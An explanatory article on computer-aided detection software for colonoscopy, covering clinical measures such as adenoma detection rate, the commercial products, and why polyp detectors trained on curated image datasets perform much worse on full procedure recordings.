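# Computer-aided detection for colonoscopy and the gap between benchmark accuracy and clinical benefit

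## What does computer-aided detection do during a colonoscopy?

Computer-aided detection (CADe) is software that analyzes the live video of a colonoscopy and marks possible polyps on the doctor's monitor. A colonoscopy is an examination of the large bowel with a thin, flexible tube that carries a camera. Polyps are small growths on the bowel lining. Most never become cancerous, but some develop into colorectal cancer, so doctors remove them to prevent it. Even careful doctors overlook some polyps, and CADe is meant to help them find more. US regulators authorized the first such product in April 2021, and more than half a dozen companies now make one. These detectors score very well on collections of test images, but the evidence so far is mixed on how much patients benefit when doctors use them.

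### The examination from start to finish

Some people who have a colonoscopy feel healthy and want screening. Others have had a positive fecal immunochemical test (FIT), a stool test for blood. Still others have symptoms, an inherited risk of bowel cancer, or a history of polyps that calls for repeat examinations (surveillance).

Preparation starts the day before, with a restricted diet and a strong laxative, because stool left in the bowel hides the lining. Patients usually have a sedative or painkillers for the procedure. The endoscopist (the clinician who performs the colonoscopy) pushes the tube in through the rectum and along the large bowel to the cecum, the pouch at its far end. The endoscopist does most of the searching while slowly drawing the tube out, looking behind folds and washing away residue. The time spent on this inspection is called the withdrawal time. Under the European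 standards set out in *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic*, bowel preparation should be adequate in at least 90% of examinations, and the endoscopist should reach the cecum in at least 90%.

Endoscopists usually remove polyps during the same examination. European guidelines recommend removing all polyps except tiny ones in the last stretch of bowel that the endoscopist is confident are not adenomas, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence software to help detect and characterise colorectal polyps* (2025). (NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, assesses medical technology for Britain's National Health Service.) Removal raises the risk of bleeding and of perforating the bowel. The type of polyp is known for certain only after a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope, and the patient may wait three weeks for the result.

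The findings help decide when the patient should come back. British guidelines treat a patient as high-risk after two or more premalignant polyps if at least one is advanced, or after five or more premalignant polyps of any size. So finding one more 3 mm adenoma in a patient who already has four premalignant polyps can lead to another colonoscopy.

### Adenomas, serrated lesions and size

The polyps that matter most here are adenomas, a common type that can develop into cancer, and sessile serrated lesions (SSLs), which are flat, pale and hard to see. Serrated polyps are named for their saw-toothed look under the microscope. Most are harmless, but about a fifth are SSLs, which NICE describes as more likely than other serrated polyps to become cancer if not removed.

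A polyp's size is a rough guide to its cancer risk. European guidelines class a polyp as diminutive at 5 mm or less, small at 6 to 9 mm, intermediate at 10 to 19 mm and large from 20 mm. An advanced adenoma is at least 10 mm across or has higher-risk features under the microscope, such as severely abnormal cells. According to the review *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (2025), diminutive polyps carry a low risk of turning malignant, while advanced adenomas have a much stronger link to cancer. Statistics that simply count adenomas don't reflect this difference, because a 4 mm adenoma and a 15 mm adenoma each count as one.

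### Two ways to miss a polyp

An endoscopist can miss a polyp that never comes into view because it sits behind a fold or under residue, or because the camera passes too quickly. The endoscopist can also fail to notice a polyp that is plainly visible on the monitor. The tandem study *Lower Adenoma Miss Rate of Computer-aided Detection-Assisted Colonoscopy* starts from this distinction and puts the share of adenomas missed in screening, for both reasons combined, at up to 30%.

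Computer-aided detection (CADe) can directly help only with polyps that are visible but unnoticed. It receives the same video as the endoscopist, so it cannot detect a polyp hidden behind a fold. *Trial protocol for COLO‐DETECT*, the plan for a British trial of CADe, lists ways an endoscopist can expose more of the lining: withdrawing more slowly, turning the patient, insisting on better preparation or fitting a device to the tip of the colonoscope. The idea for CADe came partly from the finding that endoscopists detect more polyps when a second person watches the monitor, and the protocol describes CADe as "essentially a virtual second observer".

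In *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps*, Ahmad, Mazomenos and colleagues (2023) used an eye tracker to study why people miss polyps that are visible on the screen. Seven trainees and four medical students looked at still images containing 25 polyps. The images came from moments when an expert had only just spotted the lesion, so these were hard cases. Participants searched each image for 12 seconds and then marked anything suspicious. In 34.4% of the misses, the participant's gaze never settled on the polyp. In the other 65.6%, their gaze settled on the polyp but they didn't mark it. Among the trainees, 73.0% of misses were of this second kind.

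A box on the screen can draw an endoscopist's attention to a spot they never looked at. Getting them to reconsider a spot where they looked and saw nothing wrong seems harder. The study's participants were not experts and were not steering a colonoscope, so the proportions may well be different in a clinic.

The same participants also watched short video clips with 39 subtle polyps, and here Ahmad and colleagues compared them with a detector. It found 79.5% of the polyps, the trainees 30.0% and the students 15.4%. That is a big gap, but the detector also raised false alerts on about 30% of the frames without a polyp, and it ran on its own. The experiment did not measure how many polyps a trainee would have found with the detector's boxes on the screen. (Some of the authors worked at Odin Vision, which makes a CADe product.)

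### How doctors count what they find

Three measures recur in the research. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas per colonoscopy (APC) is the total number of adenomas found divided by the number of colonoscopies. Measuring the adenoma miss rate requires a tandem trial, in which each patient has two examinations in a row. *Impact of artificial intelligence on miss rate*, a tandem trial at eight centers in Italy, Britain and the US, calculated the rate by dividing the number of lesions found at the second examination by the total found across both.

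Suppose an endoscopist examines ten patients and finds one adenoma in each of four and none in the other six. The ADR is 4/10, or 40%, and the APC is 4/10, or 0.4. A second examination of all ten then reveals one more adenoma, in one of those four patients, so the miss rate is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. Finding that adenoma the first time would have raised the APC to 0.5 but left the ADR at 40%, because that patient already had a detected adenoma. If it had been in a fifth patient, finding it the first time would have raised both numbers.

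So ADR doesn't count adenomas after the first, and an endoscopist who searches less carefully after finding one won't have a lower ADR. It also excludes SSLs. The miss rate excludes adenomas overlooked in both examinations, so the true share of missed adenomas is probably higher than the measured one. Even the measured share is substantial. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) cites a pooled estimate of about 26% from 43 publications, and 34% for flat adenomas.

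### ADR and later cancer

ADR became the standard measure of a good endoscopist because it predicts patients' later risk of colorectal cancer. In *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014) examined records from 136 gastroenterologists in a large Californian health system, whose ADRs ran from 7.4% to 52.5%. They counted the colorectal cancers that appeared between six months and ten years after a colonoscopy. The rate was 9.8 cancers per 10,000 person-years among patients of doctors in the lowest fifth for ADR and 4.8 among patients of those in the highest fifth. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk in the top group was about half that in the bottom group (hazard ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.69), and the risk of a fatal cancer was 62% lower.

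Each additional percentage point of ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer. Compounded over ten points, that would be about 26% (0.97<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.74). But the 3% figure comes from comparing doctors with one another between 1998 and 2010, before any of them had CADe. A doctor with a high ADR probably also cleans the bowel better and removes polyps more completely. CADe adds boxes to the screen but doesn't change those habits, so a point of ADR gained with it may not reduce cancer risk as much.

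Studies that follow doctors over time come a little closer to showing whether raising ADR prevents cancer. In a Polish screening program, *Increased Rate of Adenoma Detection Associates With Reduced Risk of Colorectal Cancer* found that patients of doctors who reached or stayed in the top fifth for ADR had a much lower risk of later cancer than patients of doctors whose ADR did not increase (hazard ratio 0.27). However, the top fifth began at an ADR of only 24.56%. Healio's *Improved physician ADR from a baseline of less than 26%* (2025) reports a larger Polish analysis by Nastazja Pilonis and colleagues, which covered 789 physicians and 485,615 screening colonoscopies. Among physicians who started below 26%, patients of those who improved had 31.8 later cancers per 100,000 person-years, against 40.7 for those who did not. Among physicians who started higher, improvement made no visible difference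 (23.4 against 22.5).

Corley and colleagues found no such ceiling; the risk kept falling across the whole range of ADRs. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the Polish estimate for the better physicians is imprecise. Its confidence interval allows a difference of six to eight cancers per 100,000 person-years in either direction, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Still, the evidence that raising an endoscopist's ADR prevents cancer is strongest for those who started with a low ADR, and many CADe trials have recruited endoscopists who were already good.

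ADRs are hard to compare because they depend on who the patients are. American specialist societies now ask for at least 35% in screening, and the European society asks for at least 25%. In the program described in *Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program* (2025), where every patient had already tested positive for blood in their stool, the average hospital reached 51.3% in 2019. Higher ADRs were linked to fewer later cancers there too, as hospitals with high ADRs did 29.0% of the colonoscopies but accounted for 11.8% of the cancers that followed. Detection rates for serrated polyps seem to provide separate information. *Evolution of colorectal cancer screening technologies and health economic evaluation* cites a 7% lower risk of later cancer for each extra percentage point in an endoscopist's detection rate for serrated polyps in the upper part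 of the colon.

### From the camera to the box

In an ordinary colonoscopy, the camera sends its signal to a video processor, which sends a picture to the monitor. The best-known CADe product, GI Genius, is a box that plugs in between the processor and the monitor, according to a summary from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026). CADDIE, from Odin, is instead cloud-based software that takes the feed from the processor, according to its entry in the US device register (AccessGUDID, *CADDIE*).

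The software feeds each frame into a convolutional neural network as a block of numbers. A high-definition frame is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, and each pixel has a value for red, green and blue, for a total of about 6.2 million numbers. Chao, Manickavasagan and Krishna (2019) explain the principle for physicians in *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Detection and Differentiation of Colon Polyps*. The network slides small filters across the frame, and each filter responds to a local pattern. Because the same filter passes over every position, a polyp in the corner produces the same response as one in the center. Further layers combine these responses into larger patterns.

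Engineers collect thousands of images on which people have marked the polyps, and a training algorithm adjusts the filters until the network's output matches the marks.

The system has to detect whether there is a polyp and locate it. Some networks produce the coordinates of a rectangle around the suspected polyp in one pass. Others first propose regions that might contain a polyp and then classify each one, which was slower but more accurate in the early designs. A third approach labels every pixel as polyp or not. Some systems also use neighboring frames to take movement and context into account. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* (Antzoulas, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes several such designs.

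The network checks each frame of the live video. When it detects a likely polyp, GI Genius draws a green square over that part of the picture and plays a short sound. The endoscopist looks at the area, may move closer or wash it, and decides whether anything is there. The square disappears when the software no longer detects a lesion.

### Detection, diagnosis and the products on sale

A detector responds to polyps in general, and the box doesn't indicate whether the polyp is an adenoma. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) software predicts the type after the polyp has been found. The technical difference can be small. Chao and colleagues note that a network that sorts regions into "polyp" and "not a polyp" can instead sort them into adenoma, harmless polyp and neither. But CADe is meant to help doctors find more polyps, whereas CADx might let them leave harmless ones in place, or discard small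 ones without sending them to a pathologist.

All ten products that NICE considered relevant to Britain do detection, and four also offer CADx. The table combines NICE's list with the US clearances from April 2021 to April 2026 recorded in RegDataLab's *QNP — Gastrointesinal Lesion Software Detection System Class II*. A dash means that the product is not on the relevant list.

| Product | Company | CADx as well? (NICE) | First US clearance listed |
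|---|---|---|---|
| GI Genius | Cosmo; Medtronic distributes it | Yes | April 2021 |
| EndoScreener | Wision AI | No | November 2021 |
| SKOUT | Iterative Health | – | August 2022 |
| MAGENTIQ-COLO | Magentiq Eye | Yes | July 2023 |
| CAD EYE | Fujifilm | Yes | December 2023 (as EW10-EC02) |
| CADDIE | Odin, an Olympus affiliate | Yes | July 2024 |
| ENDO-AID | Olympus | No | – |
| Discovery | Pentax Medical | No | – |
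| ENDOANGEL | Wuhan EndoAngel | No | – |

The other two on NICE's list, Argus from Endosoft and EMIS from EndoPrev, were still awaiting regulatory approval.

The approved uses are limited. In the US, GI Genius is meant "to aid endoscopists in detecting colonic mucosal lesions" in real time, under standard white light only. FDA's May 2026 clearance of an updated version keeps the condition that it must not replace clinical decision making. FDA created this class of device in its 2021 decision, *De Novo Classification Request for GI Genius*. The labeling rules that came with that decision require a statement that the device is not for diagnosing or characterizing lesions. The European version of GI Genius, however, can label a polyp "adenoma" or "non-adenoma", or give no prediction. Olympus tells users of ENDO-AID not to rely on it alone to find abnormalities.

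The wording also limits which patients the products are for. In the US, GI Genius is indicated for screening and surveillance, and SKOUT for adults in the same two groups. Neither indication mentions people who have a colonoscopy because of symptoms. NEC's WISE VISION, which NICE listed when it planned its assessment in 2024, excludes patients with bowel inflammation or familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition that causes large numbers of polyps.

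## Why do detectors that score well on benchmarks do worse on whole procedures?

Researchers usually train and test detectors on public collections of images and short clips, which leave out most of what the camera records during a colonoscopy. These collections are an easier test than a real examination, and detectors trained only on them perform poorly on the rest of the video. Doerrich, Schwab and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison so far in *TRUE-Colon*. They trained four research detectors on clips from one Japanese hospital. On new clips from that hospital, the detectors marked the polyp in about 73% of the frames that showed one. On unedited recordings from other hospitals, they marked it in only 24% to 31% of such frames, with about the same rate of false alerts. Training on unedited recordings instead raised the figure to between 46% and 65%.

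### How researchers score a detector

For each frame, a detector produces a list of boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Researchers compare these with boxes that people have drawn around the polyps in the test set, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose both boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and the detector's box is 25 pixels too far right. They share 7,500 pixels and together cover 12,500, so the IoU is 0.60. If the box is off by 50 pixels, the IoU drops to 5,000/15,000, or 0.33. Many benchmarks count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so the first box would pass and the second would fail, although either would show an endoscopist where to look.

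The result also depends on the confidence threshold a box must meet to count. Lowering the threshold raises recall (the share of annotated polyps that the detector marks) and usually lowers precision (the share of its boxes that are correct), because more boxes count. Average precision (AP) combines the two across all thresholds. To compute it, researchers rank all boxes from the test set by confidence, calculate precision and recall at each step down the list, and take the area under the curve of precision against recall.

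Suppose three frames each show one polyp, and the detector draws four boxes. Ranked by confidence, the first, second and fourth boxes are correct and the third is wrong. Precision is 1/1 at the first polyp, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and the AP is the average of these, about 0.92. If we add video without polyps, and the detector draws two false boxes there that rank between its first and second correct ones, precision at the three polyps becomes 1/1, 2/4 and 3/6. The AP falls to 0.67, even though the detector does just as well on the polyps. So AP depends partly on how many negative frames (frames in which no polyp is annotated) the test set contains.

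Papers usually report mean average precision (mAP), which is AP averaged over all the kinds of object that a detector detects. Polyp detectors detect only one kind, so their mAP equals their AP. The mAP50 score uses an IoU cutoff of 0.5, and mAP50:95 is the average of the scores at ten cutoffs from 0.50 to 0.95.

Other measures ignore how tightly the box fits. Sensitivity per frame is the share of polyp frames in which the detector raises a correct alert. The false-positive rate per frame is the share of negative frames in which it raises any alert. Sensitivity per lesion is the share of polyps that the detector finds, and it depends heavily on what counts as finding one. Some studies require the detector to mark the polyp in only a single frame, while others require it to do so in half of the frames in which the polyp is visible.

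These definitions vary between papers, which makes their scores hard to compare. Doerrich and colleagues accept any overlap between the boxes. *Assessing clinical efficacy of polyp detection models using open-access datasets* (Marchese Aizenman, Salvagnini and colleagues, 2024) requires an IoU of at least 0.2 for every polyp in the frame.

### What the public datasets contain

| Dataset | What it holds | Size | Frames with a polyp |
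|---|---|---|---|
| CVC-ClinicDB | Still images | 612 images | 100% |
| PICCOLO | Still images | 3,433 images, 76 lesions | 99% |
| KUMC | Short clips | 37,899 frames, 80 polyps | 95% |
| SUN | Short clips | 158,690 frames, 100 polyps | 31% |
| REAL-Colon | Full recordings | 2,757,723 frames, 132 polyps | 12% |

Dataset makers deliberately selected the still images and many of the clips. According to Schwab (2026), a master's thesis by one of TRUE-Colon's two lead authors, PICCOLO's makers picked its images by hand, and KUMC's removed frames with motion blur, poor focus or extreme lighting changes. Only 31% of SUN's frames show a polyp, but all the frames without one come from 13 polyp-free cases. The other 100 cases each center on one lesion.

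In May 2024, Biffi, Antonelli and colleagues (2024), in *REAL-Colon*, published the first large public set of complete, fully annotated procedures. It contains 60 recordings from six centers in the US, Italy, Austria and Japan, and each runs from start to finish without a pause. Fourteen of the 60 contain no polyp. For the others, annotators began at the moment when the endoscopist had removed a polyp and worked backward, frame by frame, to its first appearance. (Cosmo, the company behind GI Genius, did the annotation, and several of the authors of this paper and of the one by Marchese Aizenman and colleagues work there.)

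The recordings show how a polyp looks before anyone has noticed it. At first it tends to fill only a small part of the picture, whatever its real size, and it can be anywhere in the frame. Later the endoscopist moves closer and centers it. Polyps also often go out of view, and only 10 of the 132 stayed visible without a gap of more than a second. Biffi and colleagues trained a simple detector on these recordings, and it did worst just after a polyp appeared. Its AP, averaged over the ten IoU cutoffs, was 0.138 in the first second, 0.179 over the first three seconds and 0.217 over all frames.

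Polyps also appear in few of the frames in other collections of whole procedures. The survey *Detection of Colorectal Polyps from Colonoscopy Using Machine Learning* reports that they appear in about 15% of frames in ten full-length videos from the EndoTest dataset. *Spatio-temporal classification for polyp diagnosis* used recordings from a London hospital in which 7% of frames showed polyps.

REAL-Colon still doesn't fully reflect everyday practice. Its 60 videos were chosen from 368, and the selection process marked down recordings that lacked laboratory results, started inside the bowel or showed polyps for more than ten minutes. The dataset also excludes emergency procedures and patients with inflammatory bowel disease.

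The dataset also labels only polyps that an endoscopist found and removed. An overlooked polyp has no box, so a detector that marked it would presumably be given a false positive. Yet CADe is meant to catch the polyps that endoscopists overlook. Recordings of ordinary colonoscopies can't fully solve this problem, because nobody knows which polyps the endoscopist missed. Tandem trials reveal some of the missed polyps.

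### Frames from the same patient in training and test sets

Data leakage, where information from the test set gets into training, can also inflate test scores. This happens easily with video because a colonoscope records 25 or 30 frames a second, and neighboring frames are almost identical. If researchers shuffle all the frames and hold back a fifth for testing, nearly every polyp in the test set will also appear in the training set, at almost the same angle and in the same light. The detector may then score well only because it recognizes those particular polyps.

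Still images have the same problem when they come from few patients. The 612 images in CVC-ClinicDB come from 29 videos, according to *Real-World Colonoscopy Video Integration to Improve Artificial Intelligence Polyp Detection Performance*, or about 21 images per video. After a random 80/20 split, the chance that a test image has no other image from its video in the training set is about 0.2<sup>20</sup>, which is practically zero. In SUN, one case contributes 3,159 frames, and a random split would put about 630 of them in the test set and the other 2,500 or so in the training set.

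Splitting the data by patient or by case prevents this leakage. Doerrich and colleagues assigned whole SUN cases to training, validation or testing, and kept the patients in REAL-Colon separate too. They didn't measure how much a random split would have raised the scores, but leakage can't explain the drop they found, because their SUN scores were already free of it.

When a dataset is split by patient, the training and test videos still share a hospital, endoscopes and lighting. To measure how much this helps, Marchese Aizenman and colleagues trained a detector on three public clip collections and then added five full recordings from one of REAL-Colon's four groups of patients. On other patients from that group, its AP rose by about 5 points on average, including from 0.242 to 0.289 on the Italian recordings. A detector that a hospital develops and tests on its own patients therefore probably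 has an advantage that it would lose elsewhere. *Colonic polyp detection with object detection models*, a project summary from a Romanian university, reports that mAP50 fell by 20% to 40% on an unseen dataset, which gives a rough idea of the size of that advantage.

### Four detectors and three datasets

TRUE-Colon, published in August 2026, compares four detectors that are fast enough for live video. Faster R-CNN locates lesions in two steps, while YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 do so in one pass. RT-DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of the image to one another. Doerrich and colleagues trained each detector separately on PICCOLO, SUN and REAL-Colon, using default settings and three random starting points. For REAL-Colon, they trained on 40 recordings, validated on 8 and tested on 12, which contain 21 lesions.

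Confidence scores mean different things in different detectors. At a shared threshold of 0.2, RT-DETR raised an alert on 8.2% of REAL-Colon's negative frames and YOLOv11 on only 1.7%. RT-DETR also found more polyps at that threshold, but this doesn't make it the better detector, because it raised almost five times as many false alerts. The researchers therefore set each detector's threshold separately to produce a false-positive rate of about 4% to 5%.

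The table gives mAP50, with sensitivity per frame at that matched rate in parentheses.

| Detector | Trained on SUN, tested on SUN | Trained on SUN, tested on REAL-Colon | Trained and tested on REAL-Colon | Trained on REAL-Colon, tested on SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.738 (0.739) | 0.220 (0.290) | 0.324 (0.463) | 0.503 (0.514) |
| YOLOv8 | 0.694 (0.731) | 0.177 (0.261) | 0.413 (0.605) | 0.714 (0.767) |
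| YOLOv11 | 0.724 (0.735) | 0.164 (0.240) | 0.384 (0.573) | 0.705 (0.765) |
| RT-DETR | 0.689 (0.725) | 0.225 (0.310) | 0.488 (0.651) | 0.717 (0.728) |

When trained on SUN, YOLOv11 has an mAP50 of 0.724 on SUN but 0.164 on the full procedures in REAL-Colon, a drop of 77%. The other three detectors drop by 67% to 74%. In the opposite direction, three of the four lose little or nothing. YOLOv11 trained on full procedures scores 0.705 on SUN, nearly as much as when it is trained on SUN. The exception is Faster R-CNN, which scores 0.503 on SUN when trained on full procedures, compared with 0.738 when trained on SUN.

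Training on PICCOLO's still images worked even worse, producing detectors with an mAP50 of between 0.012 and 0.154 on REAL-Colon. Lighting may be part of the reason, since about 38% of PICCOLO's images show the bowel under narrow-band light, a blue-green light that brings out blood vessels. In the other direction, training on REAL-Colon's full procedures transferred well to SUN but only partly to PICCOLO, where YOLOv11 reached 0.554, against 0.770 when it had trained on PICCOLO.

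### What explains the drop?

The fall from 0.724 to 0.164 has two causes, because REAL-Colon is a harder test and SUN is worse preparation for it. The third column of results helps to separate the two by showing how the same detector does on REAL-Colon after training on full procedures. YOLOv11's sensitivity is 0.735 on SUN. On REAL-Colon, it is 0.573 after training on full procedures and 0.240 after training on SUN. The harder test therefore explains roughly a third of the loss, and the training data roughly two thirds. The training data matter even more for YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, while the harder test matters more for Faster R-CNN.

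Doerrich and colleagues attribute the result to the training data and suggest that curated clips give a detector too little exposure to long stretches without polyps and to glare, blur and instruments. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment can't confirm it because the REAL-Colon training set is also 18 times as large as SUN's and comes from several hospitals. Doerrich and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets differ in size and annotation as well as realism.

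A shortage of negative frames can't be the whole explanation, because SUN's test clips are 76% negative, against 86% for REAL-Colon. For three of the detectors trained on SUN, the researchers had to raise the threshold on REAL-Colon to keep false alerts at the target rate, as you would expect if the new footage contained more things that look like polyps. For YOLOv11 they could lower it from 0.10 to 0.04, but the detector still marked polyps in only 24% of the frames, so its main problem seems to have been that it didn't recognize the polyps.

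The paper suggests a control experiment: training a detector only on the REAL-Colon frames that show a polyp. Biffi and colleagues had run a very similar experiment in 2024 with an older detector, SSD, on the same 40 training recordings and nearly the same test footage. Trained on 100 frames per polyp and no negative frames, SSD had an mAP50 of 0.181. Using every available frame of the same polyps raised this to 0.272. Adding all the negative frames raised it to 0.338 and cut the false-positive rate from 8.0% to 5.4%. Negative frames therefore helped, but a fuller range of views of each polyp improved mAP50 slightly more.

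But adding more negative frames didn't always help. Adding only 10% of them gave 0.265, slightly worse than adding none. In TRUE-Colon's own tests, YOLOv11 did best with equal numbers of negative and positive frames. It did worst with half as many negatives as positives, and a mix with even fewer negatives did better. These dips may be due to chance, since training the same network twice can give noticeably different results.

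Training on more varied clips also seems to help. Marchese Aizenman and colleagues trained a related detector, YOLOv7, on 336,229 frames from SUN, KUMC and LDPolypVideo, with 380 polyps in total. On all 60 REAL-Colon recordings, it had a per-frame sensitivity of 0.40 at a false-positive rate of 4%. This is better than the detectors trained on SUN alone but worse than those trained on full procedures, although the two studies define a correct frame differently.

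Not all tests on full recordings have found poor results. Schwab describes a 2020 test in which Lee and colleagues ran a detector on 15 unaltered full-length colonoscopies and reported a sensitivity of 89.3% at a false-positive rate of 8.3%. They didn't say how much overlap they required, and their system combined 13 frames at a time, so the figure isn't directly comparable with TRUE-Colon's. The result still suggests that low sensitivity on whole procedures isn't inevitable.

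### How the share of negative frames changes the score

A detector's alerts become less reliable as negative frames become more common, even if its sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same. For example, in TRUE-Colon, YOLOv8 trained on REAL-Colon has a per-frame sensitivity of 0.605 and a false-positive rate of 0.044. The test set contains 82,106 polyp frames and 489,979 negative ones.

- Frames with a correct alert: 0.605 × 82,106 ≈ 49,700
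- Negative frames with a false alert: 0.044 × 489,979 ≈ 21,600
- Share of alert frames that are correct: 49,700 / (49,700 + 21,600) ≈ 70%

With equal numbers of positive and negative frames, about 93% of the frames flagged by the same detector would contain a polyp (0.605 / (0.605 + 0.044)). If only 7% of frames showed a polyp, as in the London recordings, the figure would be about 51%. PICCOLO's official test set has 332 polyp images and one negative image, so it can't be used to estimate the false-positive rate.

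The same effect makes AP unstable. Marchese Aizenman and colleagues scored their detector on several versions of REAL-Colon, and its AP at an IoU cutoff of 0.5 was more than twice as high on some versions as on others. On the complete recordings it was 0.372. When they kept only the footage between each polyp's first and last appearance, as a typical clip collection would, it rose to 0.507. With 100 frames per polyp and no negative frames, it was 0.539. With 100 frames per polyp and a tenth of all the negative frames, it was only 0.253. That version has about 18 negative frames for each positive one, compared with 7 in the complete recordings.

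Spread over the 12 test recordings, the 21,600 false-alert frames come to a little over a minute of false boxes per procedure. It is harder to say how much they would bother an endoscopist, because the false-positive rate per frame is the same whether one box stays on a fold for a minute or hundreds flash briefly. Doerrich and colleagues list this among their limitations and add that their measure also ignores false boxes on frames that do show a polyp.

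Marchese Aizenman and colleagues address the problem by counting false-positive events, which they define as unbroken runs of false boxes that last at least a set time. With a minimum of one second, their detector produced about seven such events per patient. When they tested it only on the footage around polyps, they counted roughly one per patient, almost eight times too few, because that footage leaves out about 90% of the negative frames.

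### Finding a polyp once and finding it early

All four detectors trained on REAL-Colon marked each of the 21 test lesions in at least one frame. Their per-lesion sensitivity was therefore 100% by the loosest definition, which requires only one overlapping box per lesion. That standard is very easy to meet, because each lesion was visible for an average of about 3,900 frames, or more than two minutes.

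Results are worse on the stricter measures. The next table gives results at the matched false-positive rate, averaged over the three training runs, so some lesion counts aren't whole numbers.

| Detector | Polyp frames marked | Lesions marked in at least half their frames (of 21) | Mean time to first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 46% | 11.7 | 63.9 frames (2.4 s) |
| YOLOv8 | 61% | 16.0 | 46.8 frames (1.7 s) |
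| YOLOv11 | 57% | 15.7 | 57.3 frames (2.1 s) |
| RT-DETR | 65% | 17.3 | 38.3 frames (1.4 s) |

Time to first detection runs from a lesion's first appearance in view to the detector's first correct alert. The times in seconds are based on an assumed 27 frames per second. The frame rate differs between recordings, though Doerrich and colleagues use a nominal 30. *real colon SfM*, a dataset made from the same videos, lists 25 for one Austrian video. Biffi and colleagues count 570 polyp frames in the first second of the 21 test polyps, or about 27 per polyp. Filming 12 polyps at 25 frames per second and 9 at 30 would give exactly that total. At a uniform 30, the times would be about 10% shorter.

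These times reflect how well the detector recognizes a polyp that is small, distant or partly hidden, and exclude hardware and software processing delay. They also depend on the threshold. At the shared threshold of 0.2, RT-DETR needed 12.5 frames, about half a second, and YOLOv11 needed 103, nearly four seconds. RT-DETR's speed came with a false-positive rate of 8.2%.

A first alert may also last only one frame, which an endoscopist could easily miss. Doerrich and colleagues therefore counted the lesions for which a detector had marked at least 15 frames soon after they appeared. RT-DETR did so for 4.7 of the 21 lesions within one second, 10.0 within three seconds and 12.7 within five. If the camera sweeps past a polyp in two or three seconds, even the best of these detectors would often give no sustained alert. Marchese Aizenman and colleagues found a similar pattern using their own measure,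 with their detector picking up 48.5% of polyps within three seconds and 78% within fifteen.

On the other hand, per-frame sensitivity probably understates how well the detectors would work in use. The annotations continue until the endoscopist has removed the polyp, so many of the frames come from after it was found, some with an instrument in the way. Missing the polyp in those frames does no harm.

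All four detectors had an AP of 0.002 or less on small boxes, which measure at most 32 by 32 pixels on the screen. Box size is a poor guide to a polyp's size in millimeters. In the earlier test by Biffi and colleagues, AP was higher for polyps of up to 5 mm than for larger ones (0.347 against 0.120), though the test set contained only four larger polyps. The low scores on small boxes matter mostly because polyps tend to look small when they first come into view.

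The ranking of the four detectors is uncertain because there were only 21 lesions, and repeated training runs of the same detector varied about as much as the detectors differed from one another. For the timing results, the researchers also left out lesions that disappeared for more than 50 frames soon after they first appeared, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. They chose the matched thresholds on the test set. That is reasonable for comparing detectors on equal terms, but a hospital has to fix its threshold in advance and could get more false alerts or fewer detections.

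The transfer results would also be hard to check directly. *TRUE-Colon* (2026) says on its software page that the team has lost every detector trained on SUN or PICCOLO, so others could only train new ones using the public code.

These are research detectors with default settings, and an approved product may behave differently. However, *Direct comparison of multiple computer-aided polyp detection systems* tested versions of two approved products on recordings from two German hospitals, and they also missed many frames. Their sensitivity per frame was between 51% and 68%, according to the figures Doerrich and colleagues quote.

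### The multi-center video challenge

Using several frames together might help, since a polyp that is blurred in one frame may be clear in the next. All four TRUE-Colon detectors treat each frame separately. *A multi-center analysis of deep learning methods for video polyp detection* (Ghatwary, Chavarrias Solano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2022 competition that was meant to encourage the use of neighboring frames, so its methods are several years old.

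The organizers supplied 46 short sequences from six centers in Egypt, France, Italy, Norway and Britain. These contained 3,290 annotated frames, 80% of which showed a polyp. The test set had nine more sequences with about 360 frames, 69% of which showed a polyp. So the competition tested detectors on varied equipment and patients, but it had the same shortage of frames without a polyp as other clip collections.

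Three teams entered the detection ranking.

| Team | Method | mAP50:95 | mAP50 | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDS-RBS | Two YOLOv5 networks and a tracker | 0.334 | 0.481 | 9.1 |
| WürzVision | Network that compares features across frames | 0.131 | 0.271 | 24 |
| IMED | Two-stage detector with a transformer across frames | 0.116 | 0.185 | 72 |

SDS-RBS clearly had the most accurate detector, but it processed only 9.1 frames per second on the team's hardware, too slow for live video at 25 or 30 frames per second. Its AP was 0.677 for polyps that looked large on the screen and 0.038 for those that looked small. In a separate task, teams outlined polyps pixel by pixel. The best Dice score was 0.787, from a system that processed 1.25 frames per second. The Dice score is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match.

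Ghatwary and colleagues conclude, on weak evidence, that using several frames together significantly improved the results. The winning detector used a tracker to link its boxes from frame to frame, but it also combined two large networks, and nobody tested it without the tracker. The other two ranked teams built information from several frames more deeply into their networks and scored much lower. In the outlining task, the description of the best system doesn't mention using neighboring frames. Measuring what the extra frames add would require running the same detector with and without them.

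The paper also reports only pooled scores for all the centers, so it can't show where the detectors did worst. Marchese Aizenman and colleagues scored four groups of recordings in REAL-Colon separately. Their detector trained on public clips had an AP, averaged over the ten IoU cutoffs, of 0.267 on the American recordings, 0.242 on the Italian, 0.269 on the Japanese and 0.171 on the Austrian. The Austrian patients had the least clean bowels on average, and the researchers suspect that leftover debris both hid polyps and looked like them. Adding 20 full recordings to the training data, five from each group, raised all four scores, but the Austrian score was still the lowest at 0.275.

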